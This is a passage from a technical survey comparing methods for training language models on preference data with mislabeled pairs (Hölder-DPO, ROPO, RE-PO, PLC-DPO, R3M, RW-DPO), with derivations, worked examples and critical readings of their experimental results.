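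The estimated noise rate is less reliable when the model is unsure. Suppose the model gives probability 1 to half of the labels and 0.5 to the rest, so it contradicts none of them. The averages are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 at γ = 2, which makes ξ 0.83 and the estimated noise rate 17%. Before training, when every σ(g) is 0.5, the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore depends partly on how far training has separated the two responses in each pair.

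### Near-ties and the tail-contamination assumption

The theory also assumes that a correct model gives flipped labels almost no probability. Fujisawa and colleagues call this assumption tail contamination, and it is doubtful when the two responses are almost equally good.

The theoretical estimate of the noise rate is η(1 − A/B), where η is the true noise rate, B is the average of p^γ over clean labels, A is the same average over flipped labels, and p is the true probability of the label. The estimate is correct only if A is negligible. If people prefer the better answer 90% of the time and γ = 2, B is 0.9 · 0.9² + 0.1 · 0.1² = 0.73. Flipping swaps the two probabilities, so A is 0.9 · 0.1² + 0.1 · 0.9² = 0.09. A true noise rate of 20% is then estimated as 17.5%.

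The practical version makes the opposite error. At the minimum of the γ = 2 loss, the model gives probability 1 to the majority answer, so steps 3 and 4 simply count the labels that go against the majority. The true noise rate is 20% in every row:

| True preference for the better answer | Estimate in theory | Estimate at the minimum of the loss as trained |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 21% |
| 90% | 18% | 26% |
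| 70% | 9% | 38% |
| 60% | 3% | 44% |

Both versions work on clear-cut pairs but fail on close ones. The last column gives the upper limit that the recorded labels place on η when flips are random, so this limit counts all ordinary disagreement as error. Training for a limited time should give a lower value, but how much lower depends on the run.

Real errors may well concentrate on close pairs, where annotators find the choice difficult. Zhu and colleagues test their method with this kind of noise, giving each pair a flip rate of 1 − σ(α · reward gap). With α = 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 is flipped 38% of the time and a pair with a gap of 4 only 2%. If pairs with these two gaps are equally common, about 95% of the flips fall on the closer pairs, where tail contamination is least plausible. At α = 1, however, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so another paper would treat the same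 flips as genuine preferences.

### Detection in controlled tests

Fujisawa and colleagues tested detection on a film-review task that suits the assumption well, because it uses only pairs whose sentiment scores differ by more than 0.1. They randomly flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels on 10,000 of these pairs, then trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, on them. With γ = 2, the estimated noise rate was accurate when up to 20% of the labels were flipped, and levelled off above that.

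The next table shows the results with 40% of pairs flipped. Detection is the share of flipped pairs that the method flags, and swamping is the share of correct pairs that it flags. Both are calculated from the published estimates and precision.

| γ | Estimated noise rate | Precision | Detection | Swamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 3% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 6% |
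| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 11% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 16% |

Precision is high at γ = 2 partly because the method flags only the most suspicious 24% of pairs, missing almost half of the flipped labels. At γ = 6 the estimate is nearly right and the model also scores highest on positive sentiment, but a user who does not know the noise rate cannot tell that 6 is the better choice. The poor result at γ = 1 is consistent with the algebra, since squared error is not a symmetric loss and label flips move its minimum.

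On dialogue, detection of flipped pairs was nearly perfect and the estimated noise rates were close to the true ones. The dataset was Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. A model can detect a flipped pair by its style, because the answer labelled as preferred is the one GPT-4 did not write. This is much easier than judging which of two similar answers is more helpful.

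As a training loss, Hölder-DPO also did best in these experiments. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of labels flipped, it achieved a 64.7% win rate with a 12-billion-parameter model, against 62.0% for Dr. DPO and 60.2% for DPO. The baselines do not include the sigmoid loss, so the experiments do not show whether the Hölder divergence adds anything beyond symmetry.

Any model's margins can rank pairs by how suspect their labels look, and a plain reward model reached 78% precision in the CRM experiments on HH-RLHF. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they present detection as something earlier losses cannot do. Hölder-DPO adds an estimate of how many pairs to flag.

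### Removing the suspects from Anthropic's data

The estimator gave a noise rate of about 25% for the published HH-RLHF labels when used with Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. This was the highest rate among three datasets and in line with the earlier reports. But the calculation for near-ties suggests that much of the 25% could be ordinary disagreement. Even without added flips, the DPO model in the Dr. DPO experiments contradicted 36% of held-out HH-RLHF labels, which does not mean that all of those labels are wrong.

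Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs and found that many had prompts a model should refuse, such as requests for harmful information. In these pairs, both answers supplied at least some of that information. Annotators had to choose between two bad answers, and their rankings were inconsistent. Some may have picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Swapping the labels would not correct such pairs.

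Removing the flagged pairs still improved the win rate of every method tested. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the reduced dataset beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full one, so the loss worked better as a filter than as the final training objective. The flagged pairs were therefore unhelpful for this model and this judge, but they were not necessarily mislabeled, because removing inconsistent or ambiguous comparisons could have the same effect.

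## Discarding high-loss pairs during preference optimization

Fujisawa and colleagues removed suspect pairs after one training run and then trained again from the start. ROPO, short for robust preference optimization, removes them during training. It filters out the pairs with the highest loss and uses a loss function that limits the damage from flipped pairs the filter misses. Liang and colleagues released a first version in 2024 and published the final one at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

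### A problem whose solution keeps or drops each pair

Give each of N pairs a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss of pair i under a model with parameters θ. ROPO looks for the parameters and weights that minimise

(1/N) · Σ w_i · ℓ_i(θ), subject to Σ w_i = (1 − ρ)N

where (1 − ρ)N is rounded down to a whole number and ρ is the share of pairs to discard. Without the constraint on the sum, setting every weight to zero would minimise the objective for any model.

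The optimal weights are all zeros or ones, although fractional weights, which could express degrees of trust, are also allowed. Suppose three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, and their weights must add up to 2. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a total weighted loss of 1.95. Moving the half unit of weight from the third pair to the second lowers the total to 0.7, the minimum. The same argument works for any number of pairs, because moving weight to a pair with a lower loss always reduces the total. Ties aside, the optimum gives full weight to the (1 − ρ)N pairs with the lowest losses and drops the rest.

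Finding the best parameters and weights together is hard, so ROPO alternates between them:

1. Train the model on the pairs that currently have weight 1.
2. Recompute every pair's loss, give weight 0 to the share ρ with the highest losses, and give weight 1 to the others.
3. For each discarded pair, build a replacement from the same prompt.
4. Return to step 1.

### Convergence without recovery

Step 1 lowers the objective for fixed weights, and step 2 lowers it for a fixed model. The objective cannot fall below zero, so its value must converge, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the procedure converges too. They assume that training never raises the total loss on the kept pairs, which a pass of stochastic gradient descent does not guarantee. They also leave out step 3, which changes the dataset between rounds.

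Even when the procedure converges, it may discard the wrong pairs. Suppose ten comparisons set a formal answer against a casual one, the formal answer is better in all ten, and four of the labels are flipped. Suppose also that the model treats the ten pairs alike and the filter discards a fraction ρ = 40% of them. If the model slightly favours formal answers when the filter first runs, the four flipped pairs have the highest loss and the filter drops them. If it slightly favours casual answers, the filter drops four of the six correct pairs. The four flipped pairs then outnumber the two remaining correct ones, so the next round of training strengthens the model's preference for casual answers.

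Both outcomes are stable. The second has a higher total loss, but neither step of the alternation moves the model from the second to the first. The result therefore depends on what the model learned before the first filtering. Usually it will have learned to agree with the majority of labels, which helps when most labels of each kind are right.

### How well the loss separates flipped pairs

A filter that runs midway through training works only if the losses of flipped pairs can be told apart from those of intact pairs before the model has converged. Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss separates them poorly, and support this with the 4-point limit mentioned earlier, for a noise rate η of 30% and true preferences of 60%. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the model gives the better answer a probability of 54%, so an intact label gets 54% and a flipped label gets 46%. If the model underestimates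 the better answer by 4 points on each pair, both labels get 50% and their losses are equal.

In general, the model's error δ must satisfy

δ < (1 − 2η)/2 · (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ are the true preferences for the better answers. With true preferences of 90%, the limit at η = 30% rises to 16 points. For the sigmoid loss, whose minimum is all-or-nothing, the limit is 50 points at every noise rate below one half.

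The 4-point and 50-point figures measure distance from different targets. A model within 50 points of the sigmoid loss's target of 100% assigns the better answer a probability above 50%, as does a model within 4 points of DPO's target of 54%. In this example, both theorems therefore require the model to favour the better answer in both pairs, and an untrained model starts exactly at the boundary of that condition.

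The logistic loss, the sigmoid loss and any mixture of them all rise as the margin falls, so they rank the pairs in the same order under a given model, and a filter would discard the same pairs whichever loss it used.

The losses differ during training. If the true preference is 60% and 30% of labels are flipped, the average DPO gradient reaches zero when the model predicts a 54% preference, where a small error reverses the order of the two pairs. The sigmoid loss keeps widening the margins without giving flipped pairs the growing weight they get under DPO. This is a good reason to train with a loss like the sigmoid before filtering, although the theorems do not prove that doing so helps.

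### The mixed loss

ROPO's loss adds the sigmoid loss to DPO's, with α times the weight:

L = 4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(g)] + 4α²/(1 + α)² · σ(−g)

Differentiating gives the gradient weight

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−g) · [1 + ασ(g)]

The factor in front sets the largest possible weight to 1. Liang and colleagues tried α = 6, 14 and 30, and used 14 in their main experiments.

| Margin g | DPO | ROPO, α = 6 | ROPO, α = 14 | ROPO, α = 30 |
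|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Limit as g falls | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

At α = 14, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14 and levels off at about a quarter of its peak, so the loss does not redescend. In the earlier example with 20% flipped labels, the flipped pairs supply 31% of the total weight, compared with 84% under DPO and 9% under the sigmoid loss.

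The loss suppresses gradients from pairs on which the model confidently disagrees with the label, and gives nearly full weight to pairs on which the model has no clear preference. Liang and colleagues describe the suppressed samples as having high uncertainty, but the model is not uncertain about them in the everyday sense of the word.

They keep some of the logistic loss because it softens the model's preferences, which they suggest could keep it from discriminating against minorities. At α = 14 the softening is slight. When 60% of labels favour one response, minimising the expected loss gives that response a preference probability of 88%, compared with 100% under the sigmoid loss alone. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the 88% falls to 81%. The minimum of the mixed loss therefore still depends on the noise rate, and the noise-tolerance theorem covers only the sigmoid part.

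A lower α worked better for dialogue and a higher one for summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because dialogue benefits from varied answers, while summarisation is more objective and its results are more sensitive to wrong labels.

### Replacing the discarded pairs

Discarding a pair also discards its prompt, which may be important. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might remove only because the pair is mislabeled. They therefore try to preserve useful information from the discarded data without using another model.

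For each discarded pair, the model in training generates K new answers to the prompt (K = 3 in the experiments). ROPO pairs each of the two original answers with each new answer and labels the original as preferred, which gives six candidate pairs. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This is a form of rejection sampling, which generates several candidates and keeps the best. On the 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, with ρ at 20%, one round requires about 38,400 new answers and 76,800 loss calculations.

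The rule that the model's own answers are always worse is hard to defend. Liang and colleagues argue that it suppresses harmful content in the model's answers and makes its output more diverse. The rule is plausible at the start of training, when many of the original answers come from stronger models, but their own results on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries that people compared, contradict it. After one epoch with 20% of the labels flipped, the model based on Mistral-7B won 69% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, with the summaries that annotators had preferred. After three epochs it won 78%. If GPT-4's judgements are right, labelling a typical new summary as worse than one of those originals would usually be a mistake.

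Choosing the lowest-loss candidate reduces this risk, since it picks the comparison in which the model most favours the original answer. But that choice relies on the same margins as the filter, so a model that has learned to favour long answers will tend to pair a long original answer with a short one of its own, regardless of which is better. The chosen pairs also have large margins and therefore small gradient weights, so a replacement keeps the prompt in the data but the model learns little about it.

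### Win rates under random flips

In their 2024 experiments, Liang and colleagues trained two open language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on three datasets with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. The datasets were TL;DR, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and the labels in the last two come from GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the dialogue models' responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts, and the summaries with TL;DR's preferred ones on 500 posts. Ties counted as half a win.

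| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 66.7% |
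| Llama, Alpaca | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 55.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Raising the share of added flips from 0% to 40% lowers ROPO's score by at most 3.4 points and DPO's by between 4 and 22. ROPO also beats rDPO in every condition, even though Liang and colleagues tuned rDPO's ε separately for each noise level and kept ROPO's constants fixed at values chosen without added flips. Their cDPO results are less useful because they print its formula with the weights for the two directions swapped, and cDPO scored only 76.3% with Mistral on the published UltraFeedback labels.

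ROPO's lead is also large without any added flips, especially on TL;DR. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the published labels contain many errors, but the results after each epoch suggest another cause as well. With Llama on the published TL;DR labels, ROPO scored 74% after one epoch and DPO 49%. If the first filtering comes after the first epoch, as the alternation suggests, the loss alone produced this 25-point lead. Nishimori and colleagues, who ran the same loss without its filter on other datasets, found leads of less than 3 points. Longer summaries could explain part of the difference, because the instruction to GPT-4 did nothing to counter its bias towards long summaries.

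Training for more epochs helped ROPO and often hurt DPO. With Mistral on TL;DR and 20% of labels flipped, ROPO rose from 68.8% after one epoch to 77.8% after three, while DPO fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The decline is consistent with DPO memorising flipped labels on later passes. The table above uses DPO's first-epoch result here, so ROPO's 21-point lead does not come from overtraining DPO.

All of these flips are random. The 2025 version adds four noise settings that Liang and colleagues call practical, and according to its abstract, ROPO outperforms every baseline in all four. Gains under realistic errors would be more informative than the table, but the abstract does not state how large the gains are.

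### What the filter discards

In a direct test of the filter, Liang and colleagues trained Llama on TL;DR with each loss and examined the 20% of training pairs with the highest loss. Flipped pairs made up 60% of this group under ROPO and about 34% under DPO. The injected noise rate was probably 20%. At 40%, the other rate they tested, DPO's 34% would be worse than discarding pairs at random. For 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped labels, the figures work out as follows:

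| How the 200 discarded pairs are chosen | Flipped pairs discarded | Correct pairs discarded | Noise rate in the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Highest loss after DPO training | 68 | 132 | 16.5% |
| Highest loss after ROPO training | 120 | 80 | 10% |

ROPO's filter halves the noise rate but also discards one correct pair in ten. It misses 80 of the 200 flipped pairs, so the tolerant loss is still needed. If the injected rate was actually 40%, the filter would still remove 120 flipped pairs but leave 280, a noise rate of 35%.

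Some of the 80 pairs counted as correct may carry original errors, and others may be close calls on which either label is reasonable.

When Liang and colleagues measured the losses of a model trained for two epochs, they used the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference, so the margin reflects only what changed during the second. If the model already firmly contradicted a label after the first epoch and then stayed the same, its margin on that pair would be near zero, and the filter could miss the pair.

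The replacements can undo part of the benefit. Adding 200 new pairs to the remaining 800 keeps the noise rate at or below 10% only if no more than 20 of the new labels are wrong. If half of the new labels are wrong, the rate is back at 18%.

### What each component contributes

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method. To measure the parts, they added them one at a time with Mistral on UltraFeedback:

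| Version | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filter | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filter and replacements | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

These 2024 figures do not support the claim. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss adds 3.7 points to the win rate and the filter adds 1.7. With 20% flipped, they add 1.4 and 0.6. The replacements add the most with the published labels, 1.6 points, but lower the win rate by 0.4 points when 40% of labels are flipped. Wrong labels among the replacements could explain that drop, but it is too small to prove it.

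Most of the other differences could also be due to chance. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 88%, the standard error of a single result is about 1.1 points, and only the gain from ROPO's loss at 40% flips is clearly larger than that. The DPO figure for 0% flips is the published score of another team's model, Zephyr-7B-β, so the apparent 1.4-point drop from switching to ROPO's loss does not come from a controlled comparison.

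The filter also has less room to improve results because it is added after the tolerant loss, which already protects the model from many flipped pairs. Filtering under plain DPO might help more, since each flipped pair does more harm there, or less, since DPO's losses identify flipped pairs less well. The ablation does not test this.

### How much to discard

Liang and colleagues tried discarding ρ = 10%, 20% and 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, and 20% and 30% worked better than 10%. They attribute this to the noise rate in preference data, which they put at 20% to 30% in general. They recommend 20% because discarding more risks removing many good pairs.

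That recommendation assumes a particular noise level, but noise levels differ widely between datasets. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Cleanlab flagged only 6.1% of UltraFeedback. If the true noise rate were close to that, discarding 20% of pairs (ρ = 20%) would remove about 139 correct pairs per 1,000, even if the filter caught every mislabeled pair.

The ROPO experiments also show that ρ, the share of pairs discarded, does not have to match the noise rate. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels raises the total to 44%. ROPO lost little performance at this setting, even though it discarded less than half that share. A preference for ρ = 20% over 10% is therefore weak evidence that 20% of the labels are wrong.

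A simple model shows the cost of setting ρ too high or too low. Suppose the losses of correct and flipped pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. This reproduces the 60% precision above for a noise rate and a ρ of 20%. Holding the distance fixed gives these counts per 1,000 pairs:

| True noise rate | ρ | Flipped pairs discarded | Correct pairs discarded | Noise rate in the rest |
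|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 75 | 25 | 14% |
| 20% | 20% | 120 | 80 | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 149 | 151 | 7% |
| 20% | 40% | 167 | 233 | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 36 | 164 | 2% |
| 40% | 20% | 173 | 27 | 28% |

At a noise rate of 20%, the first hundred discarded pairs include 75 flipped ones, the second hundred 45, the third 29 and the fourth 18. Each increase in ρ makes the remaining data cleaner but discards more correct pairs than the increase before it. The last row is probably optimistic, because a model trained on 40% wrong labels should separate flipped pairs from correct ones less well than a model trained on 20%.

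ROPO can also compensate more easily for a ρ that is too low than for one that is too high. If ρ is too low, the mixed loss still reduces the influence of flipped pairs that the model strongly contradicts. Only the replacements make up for comparisons lost to a high ρ, and their labels are doubtful. A low ρ is therefore safer, at least when the dataset is small or varied enough that each comparison carries information the others lack.

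With a fixed ρ, the filter discards the same share of pairs even when no labels are flipped. In the earlier example with a true preference of 70% and no flipped labels, a filter with ρ = 20% would remove two thirds of the minority labels and raise the apparent majority to 88%.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding a fixed share of pairs can remove too many or too few, and they suggest adapting the share to the data. Hölder-DPO's estimate of the noise rate could be used to set it. But that estimate can include ordinary disagreement over close pairs as well as errors, so the filter would discard the most pairs from datasets where annotators legitimately differ.

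## Lowering or reversing the weight of single pairs

A flipped pair still contains a correct comparison, recorded the wrong way round. ROPO's filter discards such pairs. *PLC-DPO* argues for correcting them instead, because a model that detects the flip can train on the reversed label. But if the model mistakes a correct label for a flipped one, reversing it adds an error to the data, while dropping the pair only loses one comparison.

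The choice between reversing, dropping and keeping flagged pairs depends on the precision p, the share of flagged pairs that are flipped. If a correct label in training counts as +1, a wrong label as −1 and a dropped pair as 0, reversing the flagged pairs scores an average of 2p − 1 per pair, and keeping them scores 1 − 2p. Reversing therefore beats dropping only if p is above one half, and below that, keeping the labels unchanged beats both.

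Under DPO, some pairs are more informative than others, which the count does not reflect. A flipped pair at a margin of −4 moves the model in the wrong direction with a gradient weight of 0.98. Reversing the label corrects the direction but reduces the weight to 0.02, because the model's ranking already matches the reversed label. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing the wrong gradient, which dropping the pair also does. Reversal adds more when the margin is close to zero, but such a margin gives little evidence that the label is wrong.

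### RE-PO and the probability that a label is correct

*RE-PO*, an ICLR 2026 paper, treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable. Every annotator has a reliability s, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct. Training alternates between the two steps of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. The E-step computes the probability w that a label is correct:

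w = s · σ(g) / [s · σ(g) + (1 − s) · σ(−g)]

This is the earlier application of Bayes' rule, with the model's margin g in place of the true reward gap. The M-step trains the model on both directions of the pair, with the loss

w · [−log σ(g)] + (1 − w) · [−log σ(−g)]

and sets s to the average of w over that annotator's labels. The loss is cDPO's, except that each pair has its own ε, equal to 1 − w. In practice, RE-PO takes one training step per batch and moves s a tenth of the way towards the batch average. If a dataset does not identify its annotators, all labels share one s, which starts at 0.9.

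Knowing an annotator's reliability can greatly change the estimated chance that their label is correct. At a margin of −1, that chance is 87% for an annotator with a reliability of 0.95 and 36% for one with a reliability of 0.6.

The RE-PO paper describes the loss as turning the update around when w approaches zero. The algebra does not support this. The gradient weight is w − σ(g), and w is larger than σ(g) whenever s is above one half, so the pair keeps pulling towards its recorded label, only more weakly. For s = 0.9:

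| Margin g | Probability w that the label is correct | Weight under RE-PO | Weight under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 77% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −4 | 14% | 0.12 | 0.98 |

RE-PO reverses an annotator's labels only if that annotator's s falls below one half, and then it reverses all of them. If all annotators share one s above one half, each step follows the gradient of a redescending loss, −log[s · σ(g) + (1 − s) · σ(−g)]. This is the exact loss for labels that flip at random with probability 1 − s. Luo and colleagues trace it to a 1988 paper by the statistician John Copas.

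### What the reliability estimate needs

Under RE-PO's convergence theorem, repeated updates bring s to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, provided the model's probabilities match the true preferences exactly and are not all 50%.

The theorem's result depends mainly on the condition of perfect calibration. Suppose the first answer wins 70% of the labels on one kind of pair. If the model gives that answer a probability of 90%, the updates take s from 0.9 to 0.84, then to 0.80, and eventually to 0.75. If the model gives it 80%, s ends at 0.83, and if the model gives it 70%, s ends at 1. These are the same combinations of preference strength and noise rate that could not be distinguished from the labels alone. In the theorem, s reaches the correct value because the model's probability is assumed to match the true preference already, but in training the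 model has to learn that preference from the same labels.

In a controlled test, however, RE-PO's reliability estimates closely followed the true values, both for a single simulated annotator and for two annotators with different error rates. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on copies of UltraFeedback with different shares of flipped labels, and used GPT-4o's labels to define each copy's true reliability. The added errors were random, though, and equally likely on close and clear-cut pairs.

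The starting value of s also matters more than the theorem implies. At the first step every margin is 0, so w equals s on every pair and the batch average is also s. Until the margins spread out, s is therefore the user's guess at one minus the noise rate. With Mistral-7B, a starting value of 0.9 gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a public set of test prompts. Values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 each gave a rounded 31%. Without the length adjustment, all four results lie between 31.7% and 33.3%, so the advantage of 0.9 may be partly luck.

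According to the paper, RE-PO may fail if the model starts out badly misaligned, because the E-step may then give wrong labels high confidence. The method's developers did not see this in their runs, which all started from models that already followed instructions well.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO does reverse individual pairs, and it adds a third state, the tie, for pairs that should not push the model in either direction. Each training step has four parts:

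1. Subtract a running average of recent margins from each pair's margin and divide by their running standard deviation. The result is the standardized margin z.
2. Give the pair three scores: z/0.55 for clean, −z/0.55 for flipped and −|z|/1.15 for tied, each plus a constant that sets the initial preference for that state. A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1.
3. Use these weights to mix three losses: −log σ(g) for clean, −log σ(−g) for flipped and log(1 + e^|g|) for tied. The tie loss pushes the margin towards zero.
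4. Blend this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture gets a share γC of the total.

The confidence gate C is 0 when the three weights are equal and 1 when a single state has all the weight. The factor γ is 0 during the warm-up, the first 7% of training, so the model trains with plain DPO. After the warm-up, γ rises to 0.85. The 7% and 0.85 come from the preset that the developers call "aggressive" and use in their main tests.

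If the initial constants are equal, a pair with z = −1 gets weights of 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied, and C is 0.90. After the warm-up, about 70% of the pair's loss goes to the reversed label and 26% to the recorded one. If the margin itself is close to zero, the pair pulls the model towards the reversed label about two fifths as strongly as DPO would have pulled it towards the recorded label.

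PLC-DPO may reverse a pair even when the model agrees with the annotator, because it subtracts the average margin and so compares pairs with one another. If margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has a standardized margin of z = −1, and PLC-DPO may reverse it although the margin is positive. Luo and colleagues do not subtract the average in RW-DPO, so a negative z there always means that the model disagrees with the label.

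### Which parts of PLC-DPO matter

The developers removed one component at a time and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one epoch on the published UltraFeedback labels. The table gives the average win rate against plain DPO over four sets of test prompts:

| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No tie state | 57.6% |
| No standardization of margins | 57.5% |
| Lower weights only, no reversal or ties | 53.4% |
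| No flip state | 51.6% |
| No warm-up and no gate | 48.9% |

Reversal appears to contribute a lot, since the full method does 5.6 points better than lowering weights alone across four test sets. But the developers chose those sets because the trend was clearest there. On two other sets, the full method did worse than DPO with the same language model.

Removing both the warm-up and the gate causes the largest drop, 10 points. Separate runs with the larger Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the gate matters more than the warm-up. With the gate but no warm-up, the average win rate over three test sets was 57.9%, compared with 58.3% for the default. A warm-up of 15% gave 64.4% and one of 30% gave 59.1%, so these single runs vary too much to identify a best length.

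No labels were deliberately flipped in the ablation, so the value of the flip state is harder to interpret. UltraFeedback's original labels may contain enough errors for reversal to help. Reversing some correct labels could also help by keeping the model closer to its reference.

### Does PLC-DPO confirm its own mistakes?

The model's own margins determine which labels PLC-DPO reverses, so the method is open to confirmation bias. The developers tested for this by flipping 20% of the labels and recording each pair's flip weight, the weight it received for the flipped state. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified one, was 0.731, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others.

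If early mistakes were driving the later corrections, a longer warm-up should separate the pairs better, but extending it from 7% to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.734. Only 1.9% of the total correction happens in the first fifth of training. The developers also compared the flip weights with an independent reward model on 8,000 unmodified pairs. The weights predicted where the reward model would disagree with the dataset, with an AUROC of 0.779. This is evidence that the model in training is not merely confirming its own judgments, but the reward model may share its biases, and most of the paper's win rates also rely on that reward model.

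The flip weights detected flipped pairs much less well when the developers placed the flips on hard pairs. With 5%, 10% and 20% corruption, the AUROC was 0.29, 0.37 and 0.49, so flipped pairs tended to receive lower flip weights than the rest of the data. The AUROC exceeded the chance level of 0.5 only at 30% corruption, where it was 0.59. A likely reason is that a model tends to get hard pairs wrong, so a flipped label agrees with the model and looks clean. At 5% corruption, PLC-DPO also rated "flipped" as the most probable state for 26% of all pairs, so injected flips could make up at most a fifth of those.

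Luo and colleagues reran PLC-DPO for two epochs with random flips and found that its corrections targeted flipped pairs no better than chance. When 10%, 20% and 30% of labels were flipped, those pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total weight that the loss put on reversed labels. The apparent conflict with the AUROC of 0.731 may come from how the weights were measured. The PLC-DPO developers accumulated the flip weights over the whole run, while Luo and colleagues recalculated them from the final model. That model may have memorised many flipped labels, which would give those pairs ordinary margins. The rerun therefore does not show that the corrections were random throughout training, but it is a reason to doubt that finding flips explains the method's good win rates.

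### R3M: one correction term per pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair a correction term δ. Their method, R3M, models the probability of a recorded label as σ(g + δ), so a large δ can explain a label that the model contradicts. A penalty of λδ keeps most of these terms at zero. For a fixed model, the best value is

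δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0}

Substituting this into the loss limits the gradient weight to the smaller of σ(−g) and λ. With λ = 0.2 and a margin of −4, δ is 5.4 and the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.2. This limits the influence of a contradicted pair, but the influence does not fall back to zero, and R3M never reverses a label. The limit also applies to many ordinary pairs. At this λ, every pair with a margin below 1.4 has a positive δ, including all pairs at the start of DPO training.

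Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward shrinks as the dataset grows, if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The share of corrupted labels must then approach zero, so the theorem does not cover a fixed noise rate such as 20%. The theorem also gives little support to the correction terms, because it sets the penalty weight λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over n pairs. Raising a pair's correction term δ by one unit then adds 1/n to the penalty and always lowers the average loss by less than that. Every δ therefore stays at zero, and the theorem as printed describes ordinary training with few outliers.

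The tests of R3M on simulated robots include errors that are not random. In one test, the simulated annotator gives too much weight to the end of each clip, as a short-sighted person might. R3M outperformed standard reward learning on all three robots under every type of error.

R3M corrects a whole pair at once, as do RE-PO and PLC-DPO. PORT, by contrast, weights individual tokens.

### RW-DPO: most weights stay at 1

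RW-DPO gives each pair its own reliability w and models the probability of the recorded label as

w · σ(g) + (1 − w) · σ(−g)

This has the same form as RE-PO's model, with one weight per pair instead of one per annotator. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is fully reversed. With a free weight for every pair, the model could fit any label by treating it as wrong, so Luo and colleagues penalise low weights. The penalty rises steeply as w first drops below 1, which keeps most weights at exactly 1, and then levels off, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite.

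The user sets two constants. The cut c is the size of contradiction, in standard deviations, at which a pair starts to lose weight. The saturation weight w_sat is the point below which losing more weight costs nothing extra. To update a pair, RW-DPO divides its margin by a robust estimate of the standard deviation, which gives z, and computes the agreement t = tanh(z/2), a number between −1 and 1. If t is zero or positive, w becomes 1. Otherwise

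w = min{1, v(1 + |t|) / [2|t|(1 + v)]}, where v = (e^c − 1) · [1 − log w_old / log w_sat]

Here w_old is the weight from the previous pass. Once w_old is at or below w_sat, v and the new weight are both zero.

A pair three standard deviations on the wrong side has z = −3 and t = −0.905. In the language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 and w_sat = 0.005. On the first pass w_old is 1, so v = e^0.85 − 1 = 1.34, and the new weight is 1.34 × 1.905 / (2 × 0.905 × 2.34) = 0.60. If the margin stays the same, the weight falls to 0.58 on the second pass and settles at 0.57 on the third.

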